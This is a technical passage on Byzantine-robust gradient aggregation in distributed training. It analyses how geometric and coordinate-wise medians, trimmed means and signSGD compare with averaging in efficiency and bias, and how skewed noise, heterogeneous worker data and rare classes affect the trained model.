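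The gain comes from differences in noise level between updates. In many dimensions, a worker whose noise is three times as strong sends an update about three times as far from θ, and the geometric median gives it a third of the weight. The mean gives it full weight. (The most precise choice would be a ninth, in proportion to the inverse of the variance.)

Suppose that one worker in ten has three times the usual noise in every coordinate, for example because its batch is a ninth of the usual size. In high dimensions, the geometric median's efficiency relative to averaging is 1.57, compared with 0.998 for the coordinate-wise median.

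Student's t noise shows the same pattern if all coordinates of an update share one random scale. At three degrees of freedom, the high-dimensional efficiency is 2.55 for the geometric median and 1.62 for the coordinate-wise median. If one direction dominates the noise, this advantage shrinks but may not disappear. For t-distributed curves with the covariance of Brownian motion, *The spatial distribution in infinite dimensional spaces and related quantiles and depths* reports that the geometric median's efficiency is 2.135 at three degrees of freedom and stays above 1 up to nine.

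With independent Laplace noise in every coordinate, however, the extreme entries average out within each squared distance, so all updates are again about equally far away and the geometric median's efficiency approaches 1. The coordinate-wise median's efficiency is 2 in that case. Which median is more precise therefore depends on whether extreme noise affects whole updates or single entries. Large batches weaken both medians' advantages because each worker's average becomes nearly Gaussian, but workers with unequal batches still differ in noise level.

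### How far is the geometric median from the mean?

With skewed noise, the geometric median generally estimates a value other than the mean, but the gap can shrink as the dimension d grows. Schwank and Drton (2025), in *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions*, prove that, under certain conditions, the gap in each coordinate is at most a constant divided by d, so the Euclidean length of the whole gap is at most a constant divided by √d.

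The argument starts from the weighted average. In coordinate k, the gap between the geometric median and the mean μ is

E[(X_k − μ_k)/r] / E[1/r]

where X is a random update and r its distance from the geometric median. If r were independent of X_k, the numerator would be zero. It isn't quite independent, because X_k contributes to the distance, but it is only one of d contributions. An unusually large entry makes the update slightly more distant and lowers its weight slightly, which moves the geometric median away from the longer tail. For independent coordinates, Schwank and Drton's expansion of the gap is

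gap in coordinate k ≈ −E[(X_k − μ_k)³] / (2·σ̄²·d)

where σ̄² is the average variance of the coordinates.

If the d coordinates have independent exponential distributions with mean 1, the third central moment is 2 and the geometric median falls about 1/d below the mean in each coordinate. With 10,000 coordinates, that gap is 0.0001 in each and 0.01 for the whole vector. The coordinate-wise median is below the mean by 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307 in each coordinate, or about 31 for the whole vector. Averaging examples in batches of n makes the geometric median's gap smaller still, in proportion to 1/(nd), because it divides the third central moment by n² and the variance by n.

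The proof requires coordinates more than M positions apart to be independent, for some fixed M. It also assumes bounded probability densities, bounded moments of at least third order, and a standard deviation in every coordinate that stays above a fixed minimum. The independence condition is the most demanding. If all coordinates move with the same exponential variable, the updates lie on a line, and the geometric median is the ordinary median along that line. It then differs from the mean by 31% of a standard deviation, however many dimensions there are.

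Schwank and Drton's simulations used exponential, skew-normal and Pareto distributions and matched the predicted rates, although the heaviest-tailed Pareto approached its rate slowly. They also note that because the mean is not robust, a median close to it might not be robust either. They answer that this depends on the kind of corruption. The geometric median is not always robust when corruption affects scattered entries across many updates. But it does protect against a Byzantine worker, which corrupts a whole update, because an update ten times as far away as the others still has only a tenth of their weight.

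Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, allow much more dependence between coordinates and obtain a weaker bound. They show that the gap is never larger than √tr(Σ), and also never larger than

√‖Σ‖ · √(E[1/r²]) / E[1/r]

The factor √‖Σ‖ is the standard deviation in the noisiest direction. The remaining ratio is large only if updates often fall very close to the geometric median, which is unlikely when the noise is spread over many directions. Minsker and Strawn bound the ratio by a constant independent of d for several classes of distributions. One is linear mixtures of independent variables with bounded densities, provided the effective rank is at least 4. Another is distributions with bounded density whose covariance eigenvalues have an arithmetic mean not much larger than their geometric mean. Under these conditions the gap does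 not grow with the dimension, though the bound does not show that it shrinks.

They apply this to the median of means. If Σ is now the covariance of a single example's gradient, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−√m) the error for N = mn examples is at most

C · (√(tr(Σ)/N) + √(‖Σ‖/n))

where C depends on the class of distributions but not on d. The first term is the typical error of averaging all N examples. The second, which comes from the bias, does not shrink as workers join. It is smaller than the first as long as there are fewer workers than the effective rank. A hundred workers would satisfy this easily if the noise had thousands of comparable directions, but not if two or three directions dominated. Since this is an upper bound, exceeding the threshold does not mean that the bias is actually large.

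### Do the gradients of neural networks qualify?

Measurements of gradient noise contradict the assumption of equal variance. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) examined networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and networks with random weights. In both, the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance roughly followed a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k^(−α) for some exponent α, except for a few of the largest. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) found power-law noise in a fully connected network at various batch sizes. Larger batches should not change the effective rank, because averaging independent examples divides all eigenvalues by the same number.

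How much this matters depends on the exponent α. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes that when α is above 1, measures of effective dimension stay bounded however large the space is. For an exact power law with a million parameters, the effective rank would be about 2,000 at α = 0.5, 14 at α = 1, 2.6 at α = 1.5 and 1.6 at α = 2. At α = 1, the geometric median would lose less than 4% in efficiency under Gaussian noise. Minsker and Strawn's condition on the eigenvalues also holds for exponents below 1.

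Evidence from language models is less direct. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) tracked a 51-million-parameter transformer as it learned from short stories. In one stretch of training, the eigenvalues had a relative spread of 0.69, compared with the roughly 0.001 expected from noise with equal variance in every direction. Two directions also stood out above the noise. However, the paper measured successive parameter changes within a single run, which were shaped by the Adam optimiser's scaling of each coordinate. Updates from different workers in one round may be distributed differently.

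Schwank and Drton's conditions fit neural networks poorly. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input activation and an error signal, so an example with a large error tends to have large entries throughout the layer. This makes entries far apart in the update vector dependent. The conditions on density and variance can also fail. The gradient for a rare word's input embedding is zero in any batch without that word, so it is nearly constant across batches if hardly any contain the word. The bound of order 1/√d therefore may not hold, even in a model with billions of parameters.

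The loss of precision is probably a smaller problem than the bias. Even an effective rank of 2 can leave an efficiency of 0.94, and differences in noise level between workers can raise it above 1. The bias is harder to rule out, especially if workers hold different data and their updates form clusters. As with the coordinate-wise median, an operator can check both by comparing the geometric median with the mean on repeated samples of honest updates. It helps to check each layer as well as the whole vector, because a good overall result can hide large errors in layers with small gradients.

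## Why can a median settle on the wrong value when every worker is honest?

A median settles on the wrong value when the honest updates are distributed asymmetrically around their average. If all workers draw from the same data, the noise may be skewed, with many small errors on one side and a few large ones on the other. If workers hold different data, their gradients can be skewed even without noise. Larger batches reduce the bias from skewed noise but not the bias from different data.

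### Skewed noise with identical data

Let X be one entry of a single example's gradient, with mean μ and standard deviation σ₁. Its skewness s is the average of (X − μ)³ divided by σ₁³. Skewness is zero for symmetric noise and usually positive for noise with a longer upper tail. Each worker averages n examples, which divides both the standard deviation and the skewness by √n.

To first order, the probability that such an average falls below μ is

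½ + s / (6√(2πn))

With positive skewness, more than half the workers therefore send values that are too low, while a minority send values that are too high by a larger amount. These errors cancel in the mean. The median depends only on how many values lie on each side, so it falls below μ. Near the centre, the density of the averages is about √n/(σ₁√(2π)), and dividing the excess probability by this density gives the distance:

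median ≈ μ − s·σ₁/(6n)

*Confidence distributions from likelihoods by median bias correction* (2016) derives a correction of the same form from the Cornish–Fisher expansion, a series that approximates the quantiles of a nearly Gaussian variable. Haldane studied the median of a sum of independent variables in 1942, and Hall (1980), in *On the Limiting Behaviour of the Mode and Median of a Sum*, proved Haldane's results under much more general conditions.

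For exponential noise with mean 1, σ₁ is 1 and s is 2, so the median is about 1 − 1/(3n). With ten examples per worker this is 0.967, and about 54% of workers send a value below the true mean of 1. The sum of k exponential values has a gamma distribution, and Lyon (2021), in *On closed-form tight bounds and approximations for the median*, quotes a more exact series for its median that begins k − 1/3 + 8/(405k). For k = 10 this gives 9.669, or the same 0.967 per example. Even for a single example, the simple formula gives 0.667, which is fairly close to the exact median of ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

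The bias reaches its full size only when there are many workers. With one or two workers, the median is the mean, so there is no bias. For larger odd numbers, the bias is roughly 1 − v times the value in the formula, where v is the variance of the median of that many standard Gaussian values. For five workers, v is 0.287, so the bias is about 71% of its full size. Adding workers therefore reduces the random error but slightly increases the bias.

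The random error of the median is about √(π/2)·σ₁/√(mn) for m workers. Setting this equal to the bias gives

m ≈ 18πn/s² ≈ 57n/s²

For exponential noise, the two errors are equal when the number of workers is about 14 times the batch size n, or about 140 workers when n = 10. The table shows cases on either side of that point.

| Workers, ten examples each | Random error of the mean | Random error of the median | Bias of the median | Expected squared error, median ÷ mean |
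|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 111 |

Splitting a fixed amount of data among more workers also increases the bias, because each worker averages fewer examples. With 10,000 exponentially distributed examples, the bias is 0.033 for a thousand workers with ten examples each, but about 0.0003 for ten workers with a thousand each, which is far below their random error. Skewed noise therefore does produce an error of order 1/n, so the extra term of that order in Yin and colleagues' upper bound is not just an artefact of their proof.

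### Heavy tails and rare features

The skewness formula requires a finite third moment. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives an example that lacks one, the power-law density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. This density has a single peak, a mean of 1.5 and a finite variance of 0.75. The probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, so the median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. If each worker sends one value drawn from this density, the median of those values converges to 1.26 rather than 1.5 as the number of workers grows.

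With few workers, however, the median can still be the better estimate of 1.5. With seven workers, it is 0.20 too low on average and has a random error of 0.18, while the mean has no bias but a random error of 0.33. The median still has a slightly smaller expected squared error with 11 workers, but the mean has the smaller one with 13. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) describes a similar tradeoff for an estimator that takes the median of many randomly weighted averages of the data. To first order, this estimator is the sample mean with a correction for variance and skewness, which lowers the estimator's variance but adds some bias. Skewness therefore makes the median less accurate than the mean mainly in large systems, where averaging has already removed most of the random error.

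Rare features produce a more extreme kind of skew. Suppose a gradient entry is nonzero only for examples that contain a certain word, as with the word's input embedding when the model does not also use it for output. If a share r of examples contain the word, a batch of n examples lacks it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is more than one half when n is below about 0.69/r. If the word occurs in 1% of examples, batches of 68 or fewer examples lack it more than half the time. With many workers, the median of that entry is then almost always exactly zero, and the word's embedding does not change. The mean is nonzero whenever the examples with the word give that entry the same sign.

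All the workers in this example draw from the same data, and a different set of them happens to draw the word in each round. Those who draw it are always in the minority, so the median discards what they learn about it.

### Workers with different data

When workers hold the same kind of data, their batch averages approach a common value as n grows, so the median of those averages approaches it too. If their data differ, the averages approach different values, and the median of those values may not equal their mean.

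Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, give an example with three honest workers and a single parameter x. Worker i has the loss (x − aᵢ)²/2, where a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 10, so its loss is lowest at aᵢ and its gradient is x − aᵢ. The mean gradient is zero at x = 13/3 ≈ 4.33, which minimizes the average loss. The median gradient is x − 2, so median aggregation settles at x = 2 instead.

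Training with the median therefore stops at x = 2. The three gradients there are 1, 0 and −8, so the mean gradient is −2.33 and increasing x would still lower the average loss, from 10.8 at x = 2 to 8.1 at x = 4.33. When Chen and colleagues ran the algorithm from a starting point near zero, the median gradient went to zero while the true gradient levelled off at a nonzero constant.

When x is between 2 and 4.33, the median moves it away from the best value for the average loss. At x = 4, the gradients are 3, 2 and −6. Their mean is −0.33, so averaging raises x towards 4.33, but their median is 2, so using the median lowers x towards 2. If the third worker's optimum were 1,000 instead of 10, the median would still stop at 2, although the best x for the average loss would be about 334.

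The same bias affects signSGD with majority vote. Each worker sends only the sign of each gradient entry, which takes one bit, and the server moves each parameter in the direction opposite to the majority sign. Chen and colleagues prove that for an odd number of workers the majority sign is the sign of the median, provided the median is not zero. In the example, majority voting also drives x to around 2.

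*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which an odd number of workers hold −1 and +1 in alternation. With 101 workers, 51 hold −1 and 50 hold +1, so the mean is about −0.01 and the median is −1. With 1,001 workers, the mean is about −0.001, but the median is still −1. In the 101-worker case, changing one worker's value from −1 to +1 would raise the mean by about 0.02 but move the median from −1 to +1.

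If each worker draws −1 or +1 at random in every round, as in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, the median is −1 in some rounds and +1 in others, so its error averages out over many rounds and counts as variance. If each worker keeps the same value permanently, the median is the same in every round, and its error is a bias. Under heterogeneous data, as Karimireddy and colleagues put it, no single worker is representative of the whole dataset, so a rule that selects a typical worker cannot recover the average.

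### Groups of updates in several dimensions

In several dimensions, a group of workers can determine the geometric median entirely, even without a majority. This happens, for example, when the updates form three groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with half the workers in one group and a quarter in each of the others. The groups might hold different classes of images, with nearly identical gradients within each class.

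*The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* (Vardi and Zhang, 2000) gives an exact test for whether a data point is the geometric median. The test adds up the unit vectors from that point towards each of the other points, with each vector weighted by the share of workers at its destination. The point is the geometric median exactly when the length of this sum is at most the share of workers at the point itself.

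From the largest group, the directions to the other two are 60 degrees apart, so the sum has length

¼ · 2·cos 30° = √3/4 ≈ 0.433

This is below ½, so the geometric median is exactly the largest group's update, and the other half of the workers have no influence on it. The mean lies 0.433 of a side length away from that update. Moving the two smaller groups further out along the same lines would not change the geometric median, because the test depends only on their directions.

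A group with half the workers always passes the test, because the remaining unit vectors cannot add up to more than ½. If two equal groups share the rest of the workers, a group needs only 46.4% to pass. With ten equally distant groups, nine of them equal in size, the largest needs about 43%, because the unit vectors toward the nine smaller groups point in more varied directions and partly cancel.

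Below the threshold, the largest group still has more influence than its share of the workers. If three groups make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the workers, the geometric median equals the mean that would result from shares of 52%, 24% and 24%. It matches the actual mean only when all three groups are the same size.

The coordinate-wise median depends on how the groups' updates lie relative to the coordinate axes. If three groups send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each group has less than half the workers, the median is (0, 0, 0), as it is with three single workers. Once one group has more than half the workers, the median jumps to that group's update.

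Real gradients are less regular than this, but *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* describes a similar pattern in an image dataset where each class has half as many examples as the one before. Gradients from the same class are much closer together than gradients from different classes. When each worker sends the gradient of a single example, medians and Krum select gradients from the largest classes, and the model learns only those classes.

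### How large can the gap be?

The gap between the median and the mean of the same numbers is never more than one standard deviation. Let x₁, …, xₘ be the updates in one coordinate, x̄ their mean, M their median and SD their standard deviation, the square root of the average of (xᵢ − x̄)². Then

|x̄ − M| ≤ average of |xᵢ − M| ≤ average of |xᵢ − x̄| ≤ SD

The first step holds because x̄ − M is the average of the differences xᵢ − M, and the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. The second holds because the median minimises the average absolute difference, so replacing M with x̄ cannot make it smaller. The third holds because the average of nonnegative numbers is at most the square root of the average of their squares.

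Minsker and Strawn prove their bound of √tr(Σ) for the geometric median by the same steps, with Euclidean distances in place of absolute values. The coordinate-wise median has the same bound, because its squared gap in each coordinate is at most that coordinate's variance, and the variances sum to tr(Σ).

The ±1 example shows that no general bound on the gap between the mean and the median can be smaller than one standard deviation. With 101 workers, the gap is 0.990 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation approaches 1 as workers are added in the same pattern. For a distribution with a single peak, the gap is at most √0.6 ≈ 0.775 standard deviations.

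| Updates | Mean | Median | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of ten exponential values | 1 | 0.967 | 0.10 |
| Power law, one example per worker | 1.5 | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| Exponential, one example per worker | 1 | 0.693 | 0.31 |
| Three workers with 1, 2 and 10 | 4.33 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 101 workers with −1 or +1 | −0.01 | −1 | 0.99 |

The standard deviation here is that of individual updates, which does not shrink as more workers join. With 10,000 workers, the random error of the mean is 1% of this standard deviation, while the median may be off by nearly a full standard deviation.

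The bound is smaller when workers hold similar data. Karimireddy and colleagues measure heterogeneity by ζ, defined so that the average squared distance between a worker's exact gradient and the overall average is at most ζ². Without batch noise, either median is therefore within ζ of the true average, so if workers have nearly the same gradient, the bias must be small however their differences are distributed.

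A small minority also creates only a limited gap. If a share q of the workers, below one half, send one value and the rest send another at distance D, the median is the majority's value and the gap between it and the mean is qD. This is a third of a standard deviation when q is 10% and a tenth when it is 1%. The minority has no influence on the median in either case, so the gap can be small even when some workers' values are ignored completely.

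### Is the majority's value a better target?

So far we have treated the mean as the correct answer, but the majority may be right and the minority mistaken. *Robust ℓ1 Approaches to Computing the Geometric Median* gives a simple case in which all measurements are 1 except for a single 0, an evident outlier. With n measurements, the mean is (n − 1)/n and the median is 1. If the 0 is a recording error, 1 is the right answer and the mean is a biased estimate.

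Even without an adversary, a worker can compute correctly on bad data. A hospital may have mislabelled its scans, or a phone user may have typed nonsense. The worker then honestly reports a gradient that nobody wants the model to follow. If such errors are more common than genuine differences between workers but affect only a minority of workers, the median may produce a better model than the mean.

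The reply is much weaker for skewed noise. When all workers draw from the same data, a large update usually comes from an uncommon but valid example. The training objective includes that example in proportion to its frequency, so discarding the long tail removes part of the objective. In the rare-word example, the reply would hold only if every occurrence of the word were an error.

When workers have heterogeneous data, whether the median's value is wrong depends on why the workers differ. In the example of 1, 2 and 10, moving from the mean's solution to the median's lowers the first worker's loss from 5.6 to 0.5 and the second's from 2.7 to 0, but doubles the third's from 16 to 32. This is an improvement if the third worker has a faulty sensor. If the third worker is a clinic with older patients, the model has become worse for those patients because they are few. The server can't distinguish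 the two cases from the gradients alone, since it receives the same three in both.

A median particularly disadvantages rare classes and unusual clients because their updates may be the only source of certain information. If only one client in ten has examples of a rare disease, the other nine cannot supply what the median leaves out. That client is likely to be in the minority round after round, so the loss accumulates instead of averaging out. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule should not only avoid bad workers but also select each honest worker about equally often. An operator who suspects bad data in a minority of workers can inspect and exclude it, whereas a median discards errors and rare cases together.

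The conflict would be milder if one model could fit every worker's data. Chen and colleagues point out that in a neural network with enough parameters, the gradient of each example is usually small once the network classifies all of them well, so the median and the mean are both close to zero. However, training with a median may not reach that point. If nine of ten workers already have zero gradients and the tenth has a large one because the model has not learned its rare class, the mean still moves the model towards that class, but the median is zero and leaves the model unchanged.

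## How does a noisier or biased aggregate change the trained model?

Noise in the aggregate makes the trained model fluctuate around the right value, whereas bias changes the value that training settles on. Under Gaussian noise, the median's final squared error is 57% higher than the mean's, although the two make almost the same progress early in training. Smaller steps and more rounds reduce the error from noise but not the bias, so even a small bias can account for most of the error by the end of a run.

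### Both errors on a quadratic

Take a model with a single parameter x and the loss λ(x − x*)²/2, where x* is the best value and λ is the curvature. The true gradient is λ(x − x*). Suppose the aggregate equals this gradient plus a constant bias b and a random error that has mean zero and variance v and is independent from round to round. After a step of size γ, the model's distance from x* is

x_new − x* = (1 − γλ)(x − x*) − γb − γ·(random error)

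The factor 1 − γλ shrinks the starting error at the same rate under any aggregation rule. The bias pushes x in the same direction every round, until the gradient balances it at x* − b/λ. The random errors partly cancel, and the variance V of x levels off once each round removes as much as it adds, which happens when V = (1 − γλ)²V + γ²v. If γλ is between 0 and 2, the expected squared error therefore approaches

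γv / (λ(2 − γλ)) + b²/λ²

The first part is proportional to v. With many workers and Gaussian noise, the median's v is π/2 times the mean's, so the residual error is 57% higher. The table below shows the expected squared error when training starts at a distance of 10 from x*, with λ = 1, γ = 0.1 and 100 workers with σ² = 1.

| Round | Mean | Median | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.16 | 12.16 | 0.002% |
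| 50 | 0.0032 | 0.0035 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.00053 | 0.00083 | 57% |

A run that stops while the loss is still falling quickly may therefore show no difference between the two rules.

An operator can also compensate for the median's noise by training for more rounds. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to about 0.065 gives the median the same residual error as the mean, but the starting error then takes 57% more rounds to shrink by the same amount. If the step size in round t is 1/(λt) and the aggregate is unbiased, the expected squared error after t rounds is v/(λ²t). This error falls to zero under both rules, but the median needs 57% more rounds to reach the same level.

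None of this reduces bias. Suppose the model estimates the average of exponentially distributed examples with mean 1, and the loss on an example a is (x − a)²/2. Each worker's gradient is x minus the average of its batch. With ten new examples per worker in each round, x fluctuates around 1 under averaging and around 0.967 under the median. In a single round with 100 workers, the median's expected squared error is 2.6 times the mean's. By the end of training, it is about 22 times the mean's with a step size of 0.1 and about 220 times with a step size of 0.01. The ratio grows because smaller steps reduce the random error under both rules but leave the median's squared bias of 0.0011 unchanged.

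Curvature also affects the two errors differently. The excess loss is λ/2 times the squared error. For small steps, noise contributes about γv/4 whatever the curvature, while bias contributes about b²/(2λ). A bias of 0.033 adds 0.0005 to the loss when λ = 1, but 0.054 when λ = 0.01. Bias therefore raises the loss most in flat directions, where only a weak gradient opposes it.

### When the workers' examples are fixed

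In the quadratic example, the workers draw new examples in every round. Yin and colleagues analyse a setting in which each worker holds n fixed examples and uses all of them in every round. The median then has no noise from round to round, but its sampling error persists throughout training. In the example of estimating an average, training with the mean ends at the average of all the data, and training with the median ends at the median of the workers' averages. With Gaussian data, the median's expected squared error is again 57% higher than the mean's, but smaller steps or more rounds can no longer reduce it.

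Yin and colleagues bound this error for losses that have a curvature of at least λ in every direction. If a share α of the workers is Byzantine, the distance between the final model and the best one is at most of order

(1/λ) · (α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n)

leaving out logarithms and the dependence on dimension. The factor 1/λ plays the same role as in the quadratic example. The term α/√n covers the damage from Byzantine workers, 1/√(nm) is the sampling error of all the data together, and 1/n comes from skewness. The same three terms limit the excess loss for convex losses without a minimum curvature, and the size of the gradient for smooth non-convex ones. Yin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on α/√n + 1/√(nm) for losses with a minimum curvature, so only the 1/n term is avoidable.

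With α = 0, the bound becomes 1/√(nm) + 1/n. Earlier proof techniques gave only 1/√n, which would make the median of many workers no more accurate than a single worker. For 100 workers with 10,000 examples each, 1/√n is 0.01, while 1/√(nm) is 0.001 and 1/n is 0.0001. In this case the median has the best possible rate, but the rate leaves out constant factors, such as the 57% more workers the median needs to match averaging.

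Skewed noise causes an error of order 1/n, but the bound includes a term of this order even for symmetric noise. The term is proportional to S/n, where S is the absolute skewness, the average of |X − μ|³ divided by σ₁³. Because of the absolute value, S is at least 1 for every distribution, and it is about 1.6 for Gaussian noise, which is symmetric and does not bias the median. The term arises because Yin and colleagues use a Berry–Esseen type inequality, which bounds how far the distribution of a worker's average can be from a Gaussian but does not depend on the direction of the skew.

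Even with α = 0, the theorem also requires the number of workers, m, to be more than four times the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. A model with a million parameters would need over four million workers, so the theorem explains how the error arises but guarantees nothing for a typical neural network.

Yin and colleagues obtain a bound of β/√n + 1/√(nm) for the trimmed mean, where β is the share of values the server discards at each end. Unlike the median's bound, this one has no 1/n term, but it requires lighter tails and a β at least as large as α. If the operator knows that no worker is Byzantine and sets β = 0, the trimmed mean becomes the mean. If the operator keeps β = 0.1 as a precaution, the bound includes a 0.1/√n term, which is larger than the median's 1/n term whenever workers have more than 100 examples each.

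The β/√n term allows for a share β of the workers being Byzantine, so it overstates the error in a clean run. But the trimmed mean is still somewhat biased if the noise is skewed. With many workers, the expansion used for the median's bias puts the trimmed mean's bias at about 56% of the median's when β = 0.1, and about 13% when β = 0.01. For the exponential averages of ten examples, trimming 10% at each end would therefore leave a bias of about 0.019, compared with 0.033 for the median.

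### When workers hold different data

Chen and colleagues prove convergence results that don't require workers to have similar data. They assume an odd number of workers, unbiased gradients, a median with limited variance, and a gradient that changes smoothly with the model. The results depend on the gap between the true gradient and the expected median.

For median descent over T rounds, they choose a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. As T grows, their bound on the average squared gradient approaches

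2 · average of ‖gap‖² + 2 · average of ‖expected median‖·‖gap‖

The median's variance appears only in terms that shrink as 1/√T, while the gap between the median and the mean remains, as in the quadratic example. For the three workers, the gap is 2.33 at every x, and training ends at x = 2, where the median gradient is zero. The bound there is 10.9, about twice the actual squared gradient of 5.4. Chen and colleagues prove that problems exist in which the final gradient is at least as large as the average gap, so a better proof could not remove the remaining error without further assumptions.

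They say this matters in federated learning, where a phone may have so little data that each gradient it computes is effectively the exact gradient on its whole dataset. Then almost all the variation between workers comes from persistent differences in their data, which do not average out over rounds.

signSGD with majority vote has the same problem, because it follows the sign of the median with steps of a fixed length. Chen and colleagues bound the average sum of absolute gradient entries by a term that shrinks as 1/√T, plus twice the corresponding sum for the gap, plus 2dσ_m, where σ_m is a limit on the median's standard deviation in each coordinate.

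Unlike in median descent, the noise term 2dσ_m does not shrink with T. When the true gradient is small, noise can easily reverse the vote, and a wrong vote moves the model as far as a right one. But the term overstates the effect of symmetric noise with a single peak, because wrong votes in opposite directions then cancel near the optimum. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that signSGD converges in that case.

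The quadratic example shows how much noise remains. If the steps are small compared with the noise and the median's error is roughly Gaussian, the final expected squared error of signSGD is about

γ√(2πv) / (4λ)

The squared error grows with the square root of the variance v, so a 57% higher variance raises the squared error by only 25%, or about 1 decibel. The comparison is with a server that takes the sign of the mean, which the server can't compute when workers send only signs.

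Chen and colleagues write that the gap disappears for signSGD when all workers draw gradients from the same distribution. This is true if the noise is symmetric, but skewed noise leaves a gap even when the workers share a distribution.

### Failure with identical data

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that on some simple convex problems with finite noise variance, training with the average converges to the optimum, but training with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum does not. This holds even when all workers draw from the same data and none is Byzantine, and adding workers does not help.

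One such problem uses the power-law density 3/x⁴, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. If the model again estimates an average and each worker sends the gradient of one example, training with the median of many workers' gradients ends with an expected loss 0.029 above the best possible. Even the best model has an expected loss of 0.375 because the examples vary, so using the median raises the loss by about 8%. A run that fails to converge to the optimum can therefore end with only a modest, though permanent, loss of accuracy.

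When workers send −1 or +1 at random, as in the paper's example, the median is extremely noisy but unbiased, so this example would not be enough to prove the theorem. On a quadratic with constant steps and an odd number m of workers, the final squared error is m times as large as with averaging (101 times for 101 workers), but suitably decreasing steps would still bring it to zero.

According to the paper, medians and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian, but they warrant caution with small batches, imbalanced classes and language data.

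### The robustness coefficient

The size of the permanent error depends on the problem. To compare aggregation rules in general, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a single number, the robustness coefficient κ. A rule A with tolerance f has coefficient κ if, for any m updates and any set S of m − f of them,

‖A − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over S)

where x̄_S is the average of the updates in S. The inequality must hold for every possible S because the server does not know which workers are honest. With f = 0, S contains all the workers, and κ limits the squared gap between the aggregate and the mean, relative to the spread of the updates.

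Allouah and colleagues then prove a bound for gradient descent in which workers use all their data in each round and the server returns the model from the round with the smallest aggregate. The squared gradient of the honest workers' average loss at that model is at most 4κζ² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T, where ζ again measures how much the workers' exact gradients differ. The permanent error is zero if the workers have the same gradients, and otherwise the bound on it is proportional to κ.

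They give κ = 4(1 + f/(m − 2f))² for both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median. When f = 0, this is 4, compared with 6 for Krum and 0 for the trimmed mean, which is then the ordinary mean. Taken literally, the theorem allows a squared gradient of up to 16ζ² for median descent in a clean run, and zero for averaging.

The value of 4 is loose, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. With f = 0, both medians therefore have a κ of at most 1. Allouah and colleagues' proof compares the median and the mean through each individual update, which doubles the possible gap and quadruples its square. This approach is unnecessary without Byzantine workers, but it is useful when there are some, because the honest average is then no longer the average of all updates.

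The factor of 4 in front of κζ² can also be larger than necessary. If training reaches a point where the aggregate is exactly zero, the gap between the aggregate and the true gradient equals the true gradient, so the squared gradient is at most κζ². For the medians, this bound is at most ζ², one sixteenth of the published limit.

### What remains with no Byzantine workers?

The coordinate-wise median can have a κ close to 1. Chen, Zhang and Huang list values for f = 0 that they attribute to Yang, Shi and Li. The coefficient is 1 for the geometric median and k/(m − k) for the coordinate-wise median, where m is the number of workers and k is (m − 1)/2 rounded down. With 101 workers, the coordinate-wise median's coefficient is 50/51, or about 0.98. The case in which 51 workers hold −1 and 50 hold +1 reaches exactly this value. The coefficient is ½ with three workers and zero with one or two.

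Any rule that can tolerate Byzantine workers has a similar cost. Suppose f workers send 1 and the other m − f send 0. A rule with tolerance f must return 0, because the workers that sent 1 might all be Byzantine and the others agree perfectly. If everyone is in fact honest, the true average is f/m and the variance is f(m − f)/m². Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives

κ ≥ f/(m − f)

Chen, Zhang and Huang list a lower bound on κ for clean runs. A rule that tolerates a tenth of the workers being adversarial has a κ of at least 1/9, and one that tolerates a quarter has at least 1/3. The coordinate-wise median meets this bound exactly at the largest possible tolerance, so by this worst-case measure no other rule with the same tolerance can do better in a clean run.

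Chen, Zhang and Huang show that the same error persists through training. In their example, all workers have the same quadratic loss, except that its minimum is at −1 for f of the m workers and at 0 for the rest. A rule with tolerance f follows the larger group's gradients, so training can converge to 0, although the average loss is lowest at −f/m. The squared gradient of the average loss at 0 is ζ²·f/(m − f). With 16 workers, this is a third of ζ² at a tolerance of four and 0.78ζ² at a tolerance of seven. They prove that no constant step size gives a smaller long-run error, unless training never moves from its starting point.

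Other recent analyses still use looser values. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) repeats the formula that gives 4 for both medians. The formula uses an estimated share of Byzantine workers, which must be at least the true share, so an operator who assumes 10% gets a coefficient of 5.1 even if every worker is honest. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also builds on this definition of robustness and, like the quadratic example, treats the aggregate as an inexact gradient.

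Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, use distances instead of squared distances. With no Byzantine workers, their coefficient κ is 2 for the geometric median and 2√d for the coordinate-wise median, where d is the number of parameters. The resulting permanent error, 4κζ, remains even when there are no Byzantine workers, although they call it a "Byzantine bias floor". For a million parameters, it would be 8,000ζ under the coordinate-wise median.

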